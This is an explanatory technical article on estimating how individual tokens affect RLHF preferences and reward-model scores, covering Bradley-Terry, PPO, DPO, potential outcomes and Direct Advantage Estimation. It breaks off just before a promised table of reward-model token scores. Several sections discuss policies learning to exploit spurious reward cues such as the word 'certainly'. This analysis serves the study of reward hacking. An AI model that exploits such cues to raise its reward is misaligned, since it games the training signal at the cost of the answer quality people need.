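# Using Token-Level Causal Effect Estimates to Debug and Improve RLHF Reward Signals

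## Reward signals in RLHF and what the effect of a token means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and one answer may contain thousands of them. People usually judge each answer as a whole, and training rewards it as a whole, so the reward does not show which words affected it. Researchers have tried to work this out by estimating token effects, meaning how much a preference, a score or the success of an answer would change if a different token stood in a given place. Such estimates could help a developer find out why a model has picked up an odd verbal habit, or let training concentrate on the words that mattered. Researchers use "effect" for several different quantities, and how far to trust an estimate depends on which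 one is meant.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step RLHF pipeline used to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. First, the team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. The team trained a reward model on these pairs, which is a language model altered to take in a prompt and a response and output a single number. Third, they trained the policy (the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability) to write responses that score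 highly.

Comparisons have an advantage over marks out of ten, which people give inconsistently; *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) offers this as the reason for showing raters two outputs and asking which is better. To turn comparisons into scores, most pipelines use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

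Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two responses, $r$ is the reward, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$. The function $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

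$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the pairs, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. Only differences enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

The formula cannot represent circular preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of single numbers can reproduce their choices. The formula is still in common use. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) gives it as an example of how modern pipelines, which retrain the reward model as the policy changes, learn from pairwise comparisons.

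For the last step InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small, limited steps. The policy receives a prompt, writes a response and gets one reward, and the episode ends. Leaving aside an extra term that some versions add, training maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

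where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which it started and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. That term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it saw in training. The penalty does apply token by token. It measures how far the policy has moved, though, and carries no information about which tokens were any good.

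Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the policy which maximises the objective above has an exact formula, and they solved that formula for the reward. The reward of a response comes out as $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt the extra term cancels, which leaves the Bradley-Terry formula written entirely in the policy's own probabilities. One can therefore train the policy on preference pairs directly, by minimising

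$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The update is stronger when the policy's implied reward is higher for the rejected response. The preference label still applies to whole responses, but a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so DPO can also be interpreted at the token level. Several weighting methods use this interpretation.

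### What one score leaves open

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and a rater prefers "Paris, certainly" to "Lyon, perhaps". A reward model trained on such data scores the preferred response two points higher. The difference may come entirely from "Paris", entirely from "certainly", or partly from each. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the total difference, so every division of the two points gives the same 88% predicted probability of the rater's choice and the same training loss. More comparisons can separate the effects of the words if the data also include other combinations, such as "Paris, perhaps" and "Lyon, certainly".

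During policy training, the model takes one action per token but receives a single reward at the end, a mismatch described in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, that reward multiplies the update for every token in the response. If an answer containing "certainly" and "Paris" is rewarded for naming the right city, both words become more probable. Over enough samples, the effect on "certainly" averages out because the word also appears in answers that score badly, but this is slow when responses are long. PPO speeds it up with a value function, a model that predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. Neither more samples nor a value function helps if the reward model itself scores answers higher for containing "certainly".

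Asking raters to score every token is impractical when a response runs to thousands of them, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *T-REG*. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) still describes one score per response as the standard set-up, so token effects have to be inferred.

### Causal effects as potential outcomes

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing two outcomes, one of which did not happen. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with a patient, Zeus, who receives a new heart and dies five days later. Had he not received it, he would have been alive on that day, so the transplant had an effect on his survival. Another patient, Hera, would have lived either way, and for her the transplant had none. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote the effect on a unit $u$ as

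$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

where $Y_t(u)$ is the outcome if the unit receives the treatment $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ the outcome if it receives the control $c$. These are the unit's potential outcomes.

An effect in this sense is always relative to an alternative. The effect of "certainly" is undefined until we specify what would replace it, whether another adverb, nothing, or whatever the model would otherwise have written. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Statisticians therefore usually estimate an average effect over many units, some of which received the treatment and some the control.

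With text, the severity of this problem depends on the judge. A reward model can score two versions of a sentence in turn, and the first scoring doesn't affect the second. This resembles Holland's example of a light switch, which one can flick on and off and be fairly sure of having seen both outcomes. A person, however, reads the second version with the first in mind. For reward models, the harder task is writing the second version, because it should differ from the first only in the intended property. Two texts that meet this condition form a counterfactual pair, though few real pairs meet it fully.

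### Preference, score and success

A token can change a human's preference, a reward model's score, or the policy's success at its task, for example whether a piece of code passes its tests. An effect on one of these outcomes is weak evidence of an effect on another. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training set 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers whose data the models had not seen 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

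By that standard, a reward model does almost as well as a second person would. It still disagrees with the rater in about three comparisons out of ten, and these disagreements matter most when they follow a pattern. If a reward model regularly gives extra points for a phrase, a policy trained on its scores can learn to produce that phrase. A token's effect on the score therefore describes the reward model and doesn't establish whether people like the phrase.

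Even when a reward model predicts human preferences accurately, its scores are on a different scale from preference probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a token that adds half a point to the reward raises a response's chance of being preferred to 62% if it started at 50%, but only to 97% if it started at 95%. The token's effect on preference therefore depends on the rival response, even though its effect on the score doesn't.

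### Advantage, substitution and masking

The choice of alternative matters as much as the choice of outcome. Three contrasts recur in work on token effects.

The advantage comes from reinforcement learning. It is the expected outcome after choosing a token minus the expected outcome before the choice, with the policy writing the rest in both cases:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

For a language model, $s$ is the prompt together with the text so far, $a$ is the next token, $Q$ is the expected outcome after that token is chosen, and $V$ is the expected outcome before it is chosen. In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) argued that the advantage is the causal effect of an action compared with "what would have happened normally". The advantage averages to zero over the policy's own choices, so a token has a positive advantage only if its expected outcome is better than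 the policy's average at that point. The causal reading assumes that nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome. This assumption suits text generation well because the policy samples each token with probabilities that depend only on the preceding text, which makes each draw a small randomised experiment. The assumption may not hold for text written by other people or models. Pan, Mordig and Schölkopf applied Direct Advantage Estimation to human preference pairs in *Estimating Effects of Tokens in Preference Learning*.

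The substitution effect is the change in an outcome from replacing a token or phrase with another while keeping the rest of the text fixed. The masking effect is the change from hiding or deleting a token or span. Neither effect involves the policy unless the outcome does.

Different contrasts can give different effects for the same token, even in a four-word answer. The prompt is "Are whales fish?", the response is "Whales are not fish", and the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that after "Whales are" the policy writes "not" 60% of the time, "mammals" 35% and "fish" 5%, and that it always completes "not" with "fish". The expected success is 0.95 before the choice and 1 after "not". Each effect in the table is the success with "not" minus the success with the alternative.

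| Contrast | Alternative to "Whales are not fish" | Success with the alternative | Effect of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | whatever the policy writes after "Whales are" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Substitution by "never" | "Whales are never fish" | 1 | 0 |
| Substitution by "big" | "Whales are big fish" | 0 | 1 |
| Masking by deletion | "Whales are fish" | 0 | 1 |

All four figures are correct. Deleting "not" ruins the sentence, but choosing it gained the policy very little because the policy was going to answer correctly anyway. The contrasts can also differ in sign. A worse policy might continue "Whales are not" with "mammals" half the time. Its expected success before the choice is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.65, and after "not" it is 0.5, so the advantage of "not" is −0.15. The sentence is the same, and the effect of deleting "not" is still 1. Training by advantage would therefore make "not"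 less likely, while training by masking effect would make it more likely.

Masking a token with a blank, as in "Whales are ___ fish", also produces text unlike anything the scorer normally receives, so part of the change in score may come from the blank itself. Other methods don't compare texts and instead compute attribution scores, which assign each token a share of a model's output. An attribution score may match one of the three contrasts or none of them, and one has to check which.

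### A word that wins more often and has no effect

Suppose that raters compare a large number of answers with a fixed reference answer. Correct answers win 80% of these comparisons and incorrect ones 40%, whether or not they contain the word "certainly". Of the answers with the word 75% are correct, and of those without it 25%. The win rates are then:

- with "certainly": 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%
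- without "certainly": 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

Answers that contain this word win 20 percentage points more often than answers that don't, but adding or removing the word would not change the win rate. The whole difference is due to confounding by correctness, which is correlated with the word and also affects the win rate. Comparing answers of equal correctness removes the confounding here. Among correct answers, the win rate is 80% with or without the word, and among incorrect answers it is 40% either way.

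*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in audits of reward models. If the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos, a comparison of average rewards will show a large "effect" of sentiment even when the reward model's scores don't depend on sentiment.

The same error can also occur earlier, when the reward model is trained. A reward model trained on the comparisons above may treat "certainly" as a sign of correctness, because the two are correlated in those data. The word then has a causal effect on the score even though it has no effect on what people prefer. This is how a policy comes to exploit a spurious correlation, which is an association between a feature and reward that does not come from the quality the reward is meant to measure. An accurate estimate of the word's effect on the score would show how much the word raises it, but only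 a comparison with human preference or with correctness would show that the increase is unwarranted.

Comparing answers that are equally correct requires a record of which answers are correct, and data that contain correct and incorrect answers both with and without the word. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for interpreting preference data causally. The recorded label must be the rater's actual response to the texts shown. No unobserved factor may influence both which texts a rater sees and which one the rater prefers. Every combination of texts, or at least of the features that matter, must have some chance of appearing.

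Their condition about unobserved factors concerns the raters. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do, so their ratings would exaggerate its general appeal. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes this bias. But random assignment can't separate the effect of "certainly" from the effect of correctness, because the rater sees both in the same response. If every answer with the word were correct and every answer without it were wrong, no amount of such data could separate the two effects, and someone would have to edit the answers.

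### What the estimates are for

The most direct use of token-level effects is to find which tokens raise the reward score. A developer would want to know this when a response scores suspiciously high or a policy develops a new verbal tic. The relevant effects are those on the score, and substitution and masking are the natural contrasts because the text already exists.

To detect a spurious correlation, a developer must estimate a feature's effect on the reward score and its effect on human preference or some independent measure of quality. A long answer may deserve its higher reward if the extra length adds information, so the developer has to show that the reward rises with length when quality does not.

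Estimates can also give each token its own weight in the training update. In principle the advantage is the right weight, because the standard reinforcement learning update uses an estimate of it. In practice many methods use a quantity that takes less compute. Zhou and colleagues had a language model compute the probability of each token under an instruction to improve the response and under an instruction to make it worse, and used the contrast to guide DPO. Their win rates exceeded those of plain DPO by up to 3.8 points on Alpaca Eval 2 and up to 4.4 on Arena-Hard, two tests of instruction following. The contrast is an attribution score, and its construction does not make it a causal effect on anyone's preference. Better results after training are evidence that the weights were useful, but weights based on a rough guess at the important words might also be useful.

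## Estimating token effects from human preference pairs

A preference label compares two whole responses, so it doesn't directly give the advantage of each token. Direct Advantage Estimation estimates these token effects by fitting them to the outcomes of many whole responses. Pan and colleagues developed the method on video games, where the actions are a player's moves and the outcome is the score.

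### Splitting an outcome among tokens

In a toy example, a policy can write only three responses to a prompt. Its first token is "Sure" or "Sorry", with equal probability. After "Sure" it adds "!" or ".", again with equal probability, and after "Sorry" it always adds ".". Before the first token, a response has a 0.5 chance of beating another response from the same policy. That chance rises to 0.7 after "Sure" and falls to 0.3 after "Sorry". After "Sure", adding "!" raises it to 0.75 and adding "." lowers it to 0.65.

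Each token's advantage is the change in the chance when that token is added: +0.2 for "Sure", −0.2 for "Sorry", +0.05 for "!" and −0.05 for the full stop after "Sure". The full stop after "Sorry" has an advantage of 0 because the policy always writes it there. Adding the advantages to the starting chance gives the final chance, which for "Sure!" is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.75.

The effects add up for any text. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the first $t-1$ tokens of the response, $a_t$ the next token, and $G$ the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Choosing a token turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$ with certainty, so the expected outcome after one choice is also the expected outcome before the next. Each advantage is therefore $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and the intermediate values cancel in the sum:

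$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{whole response}] = V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t, a_t)$$

An analyst who has only finished responses and their outcomes has to work backwards from the totals, and the totals alone don't settle the split. Crediting "Sure" with 0, "!" with 0.25 and "." with 0.15 would reproduce the win rates of "Sure!" and "Sure." just as well. What rules this out is that advantages average to zero over the policy's choices at every point:

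$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \hat{A}(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every text } s$$

Pan and colleagues call a function with this property π-centred. After "Sure", the two continuations are equally likely, so their effects should average 0. Effects of 0.25 and 0.15 would average 0.2, so that 0.2 must be attributed to "Sure" instead.

Direct Advantage Estimation looks for the centred function whose sums come closest to the outcomes in squared error. Without the discount factor that games usually need, the loss is

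$$L(\hat{A}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(G - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{A}(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The main theorem of the paper is that the centred function with the smallest loss is the true advantage, for every token the policy can reach. Pan and colleagues prove it for rewards at every step, using Lagrange multipliers. With a single outcome at the end of a text, a shorter argument is enough. Let $D_t = A(s_t,a_t) - \hat{A}(s_t,a_t)$ be the error at token $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between the actual outcome and its expected value given the whole response. Then

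$$G - \sum_t \hat{A}(s_t,a_t) = V(s_1) + \varepsilon + \sum_t D_t$$

Squaring this produces many products of different terms, and all of them average to zero. When the policy samples a later token, the errors on earlier tokens are already settled, and the new error averages to zero over the sample because both $A$ and $\hat{A}$ are centred. The noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero for any finished text. So only the squares remain:

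$$L(\hat{A}) = \mathbb{E}[V(s_1)^2] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] + \sum_t \mathbb{E}[D_t^2]$$

The first two terms don't depend on $\hat{A}$, and the last is smallest when every error is zero. The argument holds only if the policy in the constraint is the one that generated the text, which is a serious restriction for preference data.

A neural network can satisfy the constraint exactly. It outputs an unrestricted number $f(s,a)$ for each possible token, and one subtracts the policy's average:

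$$\hat{A}(s,a) = f(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, f(s,a')$$

This suits language models, which already output one number for every token in their vocabulary.

One could instead learn the expected outcome $Q$ and subtract to get the advantage. Pan and colleagues preferred to learn the advantage directly because $Q$ depends on everything the policy does later, so it changes whenever any part of the policy improves. In the game Breakout, they found that advantages changed less than $Q$ during training. They expected the benefit to shrink in "tree-like" environments, where each action leads to a separate branch. Text is such an environment, because two responses that differ in one token never reach the same state again.

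Pan and colleagues compared their method with generalized advantage estimation, a strong and widely used alternative. In an artificial task with 128 two-way choices, where one can calculate the true advantages, the new method came close to them and the older one did not. When they trained game-playing agents with PPO, the new method had the higher average score in 32 of 49 Atari games and the lower in 10, with 7 too close to call. They ran 1,024 copies of each game in parallel, which they considered the most important setting because the estimates come entirely from the network. These runs supplied fresh data, which preference learning lacks because a preference dataset has a fixed number of labels, usually one for each pair.

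### A preference pair as a two-player game

Pan, Mordig and Schölkopf's *Estimating Effects of Tokens in Preference Learning* treats RLHF with preference pairs as a two-player game, extends Direct Advantage Estimation to that game, and applies the extended method to HH-RLHF. In this public dataset, crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's language models and compared two replies at a time. In some conversations, the crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so the dataset counts the other reply as preferred. According to the abstract, the method can estimate the effect of individual tokens on the overall preference. The abstract gives no effect sizes, no list of influential tokens and no comparison with effects known from another source.

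The derivation that follows is a reconstruction from the abstract and from the theory of Direct Advantage Estimation, and the paper's own version may differ. Two copies of a policy answer the same prompt without seeing each other's text. A rater picks the better response, and its author gets 1 point and the other author 0. The game is symmetric, so each player starts with a chance of ½, and anything that raises one player's chance lowers the other's by the same amount. Let $S(y)$ be the sum of the estimated token effects in response $y$. The predicted chance that $y$ beats $y'$ is then $\tfrac12 + S(y) - S(y')$, and fitting it to the labels means minimising the average of

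$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{2} - \big[S(y_w) - S(y_l)\big]\Big)^2$$

over the preference pairs, with the centring constraint on every token effect. Because the policy writes the two responses independently, the argument about vanishing products works for both at once. The minimiser is again the advantage, which is now an effect on the chance of winning against the policy's own average response.

The loss resembles the one used to train a reward model, with $S$ in place of the reward, but it builds each score from centred token effects and predicts the win probability directly. One could instead put $S(y) - S(y')$ through the Bradley-Terry formula. If that formula described the raters exactly, the fitted effects would be advantages in units of reward.

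With a rival and a rater, the example runs to the end of a comparison. Suppose the rival writes "Sorry." and the rater chooses "Sure!":

| Event | Chance that the first response wins | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing written yet | 0.50 | |
| The policy writes "Sure" | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| The policy writes "!" | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| The rival turns out to be "Sorry." | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| The rater picks "Sure!" | 1.00 | +0.05 |

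The policy's own tokens contribute 0.25 of the rise from 0.5 to 1. The rival's opening contributes 0.2, which is the earlier estimate of −0.2 for "Sorry" with its sign reversed. The last 0.05 is rater noise, which averages to zero because the final change is −0.95 in the 5% of such comparisons where the rater goes the other way.

In this example, "Sure!" beats "Sure." 60% of the time and "Sure." beats "Sorry." 85% of the time, exactly as the sums of token effects predict. Real preferences need not be additive. Suppose instead that "Sure!" beat "Sure." 70% of the time, and that both beat "Sorry." 90% of the time. Every token effect would stay the same, so the sum would still predict that "Sure!" beats "Sorry." 95% of the time, which is 5 points too high. That difference comes from the combination of the two responses and can't be attributed to any token in either.

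Rater noise is a bigger practical problem than imperfect additivity. Even in this tiny game, the tokens explain only a third of the variance in the labels, and the rest is noise. Distinguishing the 75% win rate of "Sure!" from the 65% of "Sure." by two standard errors takes about 170 comparisons of each, all on the same prompt. HH-RLHF normally has only one pair per conversation. The network therefore has to pool tokens from different conversations that it treats as similar, and its estimate for a rare word in an unusual context is mostly extrapolation.

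### Raters who write their own prompts

Crowdworkers in HH-RLHF wrote their side of the conversation and then judged the replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect confounding in this situation because a rater's tastes affect both the prompt and which reply the rater prefers. This doesn't bias a token's advantage after a given prompt, because the model drew each token with no information about the rater beyond the conversation. Among conversations with identical preceding text, the token is therefore independent of who the rater was, and a difference in win rates between "Sure" and the average opening is an effect of the choice of opening.

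The bias reappears when someone applies the estimate to a different mix of people. Suppose that writing "myocardial infarction" instead of "heart attack" raises a reply's chance of winning by 0.1 with doctors and lowers it by 0.1 with everyone else, and that doctors write 90% of the prompts where the choice arises. The average effect in the data is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = +0.08, which is correct for the people who wrote those prompts. If only 10% of the eventual readers were doctors, the average effect across all readers would be −0.08.

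Pooling data across prompts can introduce the same mistake into the estimates. If a network learns from medical conversations that people prefer responses with technical terms, it may also give technical terms a positive effect in conversations about cooking. The theorem rules this out only with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to separate the two contexts.

The independence of tokens and raters also depends on which pairs were kept in the dataset. If a developer discarded comparisons on which raters hesitated, the remaining pairs would no longer be a random sample of the model's outputs, and their tokens could be associated with particular raters.

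### Random assignment of texts to readers

Another way to deal with raters' tastes is to assign texts to readers at random. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) studied data in which a reader gives a single text a numerical score, such as a rating. People who like hate speech are more likely both to read it and to rate it highly, so ratings from self-selected readers overstate how highly the general public would rate it. Crowdsourcing platforms that assign texts at random remove the association between readers' tastes and what they read, and Lin and colleagues treat the resulting datasets as randomised experiments.

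Such an experiment can also predict how readers would respond to a different model's texts. Let $P^R(X)$ be the probability that the experiment shows text $X$, let $P^f(X)$ be the probability that a model $f$ writes it, and let $Y$ be the reader's rating. The average rating that $f$ would receive is

$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P^R}\left[\frac{P^f(X)}{P^R(X)}\, Y\right]$$

A text counts double if the model writes it twice as often as the experiment showed it. This weighting requires overlap, meaning that the experiment must have had some chance of showing any text the model can write. Causal preference optimization, which Lin and colleagues propose, trains a model to maximise the weighted average rating. A "doubly robust" version adds a second model that predicts ratings from text, and its estimate stays unbiased if either the assignment probabilities or the predictions are correct.

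They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta, on crowdsourced judgements of hate speech and on an experiment about American support for protesters in Hong Kong. In each case, one of the two versions beat both ordinary fine-tuning and a method that used only predicted ratings, which they show is mathematically equivalent to RLHF in this setting. They then reversed every rating in the prediction model's training data. The method that used only predictions got significantly worse, while the doubly robust one did not. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. It agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was poor (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17 between people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the win rates are a rough guide to what people prefer.

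Assigning texts to readers at random identifies the effect of a whole text but doesn't separate the effects of the words in it. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, the words are drawn at random given the preceding text, but the readers chose their own prompts. The Hong Kong experiment partly combines random wording with random assignment. Its designers assembled each text from two or three of seven themes, such as bravery or mistreatment, and drew a short passage for each theme at random from a pool of about 20. Because the passages were also assigned to readers at random, one can estimate a passage's effect on the whole population of readers. Lin and colleagues worked with single texts and suggested extending the approach to preference pairs in future work.

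*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines a related target for observed texts: the average effect of changing one part of a text over all possible variations of the rest. Estimating it requires describing the rest of the text well enough to adjust for it, but any description omits some information, and the estimate depends on which information is omitted. An advantage needs no such description because the sampling probabilities are known in principle, but it measures a different effect, since the policy generates whatever comes after the token.

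### Several authors in one dataset

Text in a preference dataset often comes from more than one model. HH-RLHF contains replies from several versions of Anthropic's assistant, and some of these replies were the ones an early preference model scored highest among many samples. Pooling them makes the model that wrote each reply a new hidden cause.

Suppose a strong model wins 70% of its comparisons and a weak model wins 30% against the same mix of rivals, and each wrote half of the responses. The strong model opens with "Sure" 80% of the time and the weak model 20%. The opening doesn't affect what either model writes next or how raters judge the response. Responses that open with "Sure" then win 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the time, against 50% overall. An analyst who centres the effects on the pooled frequencies will credit "Sure" with +0.12, though its advantage is zero within each model.

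The +0.12 estimate is the correct advantage of "Sure" under a blended policy whose token probabilities match the pooled data. After writing "Sure", this policy continues more like the strong model, so for it "Sure" does lead to better text. The estimate isn't useful, though, because nobody runs the blended policy.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, removed the requirement that the policy in the constraint be the author. They started from the sum that links the token effects to the outcome. When each action determines the next state, that sum holds for every sequence of actions, no matter who chose them. One can therefore take data from any behaviour policy $\mu$, centre the effects on a different target policy $\pi$, and minimise

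$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\Big(G - \hat{V}(s_1) - \sum_t \hat{A}(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat{A}(s,a) = 0$$

The extra term $\hat{V}(s_1)$ estimates the target policy's average outcome, and is needed because the effects no longer average to zero over text that another policy generated. The true values for $\pi$ minimise this loss, and do so uniquely if the behaviour policy explores enough.

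Centring on the strong model fixes the problem in the example. Suppose that a good main text always wins, a bad one always loses, and the strong model writes a good one 70% of the time. Its chance of winning then starts at 0.7, "Sure" has an effect of 0, a good main text has an effect of +0.3, and a bad one has an effect of −0.7. The same numbers fit the weak model's responses. It writes bad texts more often, but each still has a 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 chance of winning.

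When the goal is to improve a particular policy, the natural choice is to centre the effects on that policy. Running the policy over the stored responses gives its token probabilities. The method doesn't need probabilities from the models that wrote the responses, and outsiders don't have those for HH-RLHF. It also avoids multiplying by probability ratios like the one in causal preference optimization, which can become extreme for long texts. However, if the target policy often writes something that those models almost never wrote, few or no labels bear on it. The effects also go out of date as training changes the policy, because they are relative to it.

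The sum needs another term when chance intervenes between actions. Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as an imaginary second player called nature, whose moves have advantages of their own:

$$G = V(s_1) + \sum_t \big[A(s_t,a_t) + B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $A$ is the effect of the agent's action (skill) and $B$ is the effect of what happened next (luck), again without discounting. The user's replies in a conversation would fall under $B$, as would the opponent's tokens if one analysed a preference pair from one player's side. The effects in $B$ must also average to zero over the probabilities of the possible next states, so the method needs a model of those probabilities. Pan and Schölkopf tested the method on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and found that ignoring the difference between the two policies could lead to worse agents.

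*Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) extends the theory to agents that can't observe everything relevant, by replacing the state with the history of the agent's observations. This is closer to a conversation, where the model sees the text but not the rater's tastes. The paper's definition of luck also includes randomness in the reward, so on the last token of a response it would include rater noise. To reduce the computation needed to model chance, the method predicts compact summaries of the next screen instead of the screen itself. On 47 Atari games, the resulting agent performed about as well as Rainbow, an established game-playing system, with a tenth of the data. The experiments don't involve text, where the reduction in computation would matter less because a model's own tokens determine the next state.

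### Opening words and spurious cues

In a realistic version of the example, "Sure" introduces an answer and "Sorry" introduces a refusal. Suppose the raters care only about getting an answer. Deleting "Sure" from a finished response, or replacing it with "OK", would then not change their preferences, so its masking and substitution effects are zero. Its advantage is still +0.2, which is a real effect that occurs through the text that follows. A policy that opened with "Sure" more often would answer more often and win more comparisons.

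The advantage could be the same +0.2 if raters simply enjoyed reading "Sure" and didn't care about the rest of the response. An advantage therefore can't establish that a word is a spurious cue. Testing for that requires changing the word while holding the rest of the text fixed. If the preference barely changes, the word had its advantage because good text tended to follow it, and a developer who penalised the word would be penalising helpful answers.

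*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the signal that distinguishes preferred responses is often concentrated in the early tokens. This could be because early words settle what kind of response will follow, because stock phrases tend to appear there, or both. A large advantage for an opening word is therefore expected in healthy data and isn't suspicious by itself.

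Advantages can also miss a cue. If a policy begins every response with "Great question!", the phrase has an advantage of zero however much raters love or hate it, because the average used for comparison also includes the phrase. The full stop after "Sorry" had an advantage of zero for the same reason. Advantages therefore make a verbal habit harder to detect as it becomes more common, which is the opposite of what a developer would want. Using the average from an earlier version of the policy, in which the phrase was rare, would make the effect visible again, provided the dataset includes responses without the phrase.

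A policy's habits can also create misleading associations. If a model writes "certainly" only when it is about to give a correct answer, the word predicts success, but it stops doing so once the model uses it everywhere. An advantage estimated under the old habit would overstate the word's effect under the new policy. *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls spurious correlations that an agent's own behaviour helps to form "policy confounding", to distinguish them from those already present in its environment.

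### Using the estimates to repair a reward

No published work appears to use the token estimator to repair a reward signal. Pan, Mordig and Schölkopf claim to have estimated token effects on HH-RLHF, but their abstract doesn't mention training a policy or reward model with the estimates. The later papers on Direct Advantage Estimation do use the method to train policies, but those policies play games whose scoring rules are assumed to be correct.

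Splitting a reward among tokens can't repair it, because the effects add up to the same total. If raters favour exclamation marks, "!" will get +0.05, and a policy trained on the token effects will learn to write "!" just as it would from the whole-response reward. It may learn faster, since the credit goes to the right token. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) discusses a related substitution, in which the optimal advantage is used as the reward. The paper uses the advantage to express the hypothesis that people prefer whichever behaviour departs less from optimal decisions. Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. That is reassuring if the preferences are sound, but any fault in them also remains.

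A repair would have to remove some effects and keep others. In the example, one might set the effects of "!" and "." to zero, so that "Sure!" and "Sure." both score 0.7, and keep the +0.2 for "Sure". To justify this, a developer would need evidence that the punctuation doesn't affect quality and that the opening word does, through the answer it introduces. The advantages, +0.05 and +0.2, don't provide that evidence. It would have to come from edited responses or an independent check of the answers. If humans rate the edited responses, each one needs new labels. Scoring them with a reward model costs far less, but it measures an effect on the model's score.

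## Scoring every token in the vocabulary with a reward model

A reward model can score any text, so a researcher can find out which words it rewards by testing the whole vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used each of ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question. Sorting a model's scores ranks the entire vocabulary for that question.

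### Prompts, models and rankings

The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two variants replaced "greatest" with "best" and "worst". A single word is a reasonable answer to these questions, and no answer is objectively correct, so the ranking gives some evidence about the values a reward model has learned.

The ten models came from RewardBench, a public benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. Nine were in its top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Developers made each reward model by training a base language model on preference pairs. Four used Google's Gemma 2 as the base, and six used a version of Meta's Llama 3. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's about 128,000, so the ten models together produced about 1.8 million scores per prompt. Besides English words, the vocabularies contain word fragments,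 other scripts, emoji and pieces of computer code.

The table lists some of the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for "greatest", leaving out near-duplicates. The same developer trained both reward models on the same preference data.

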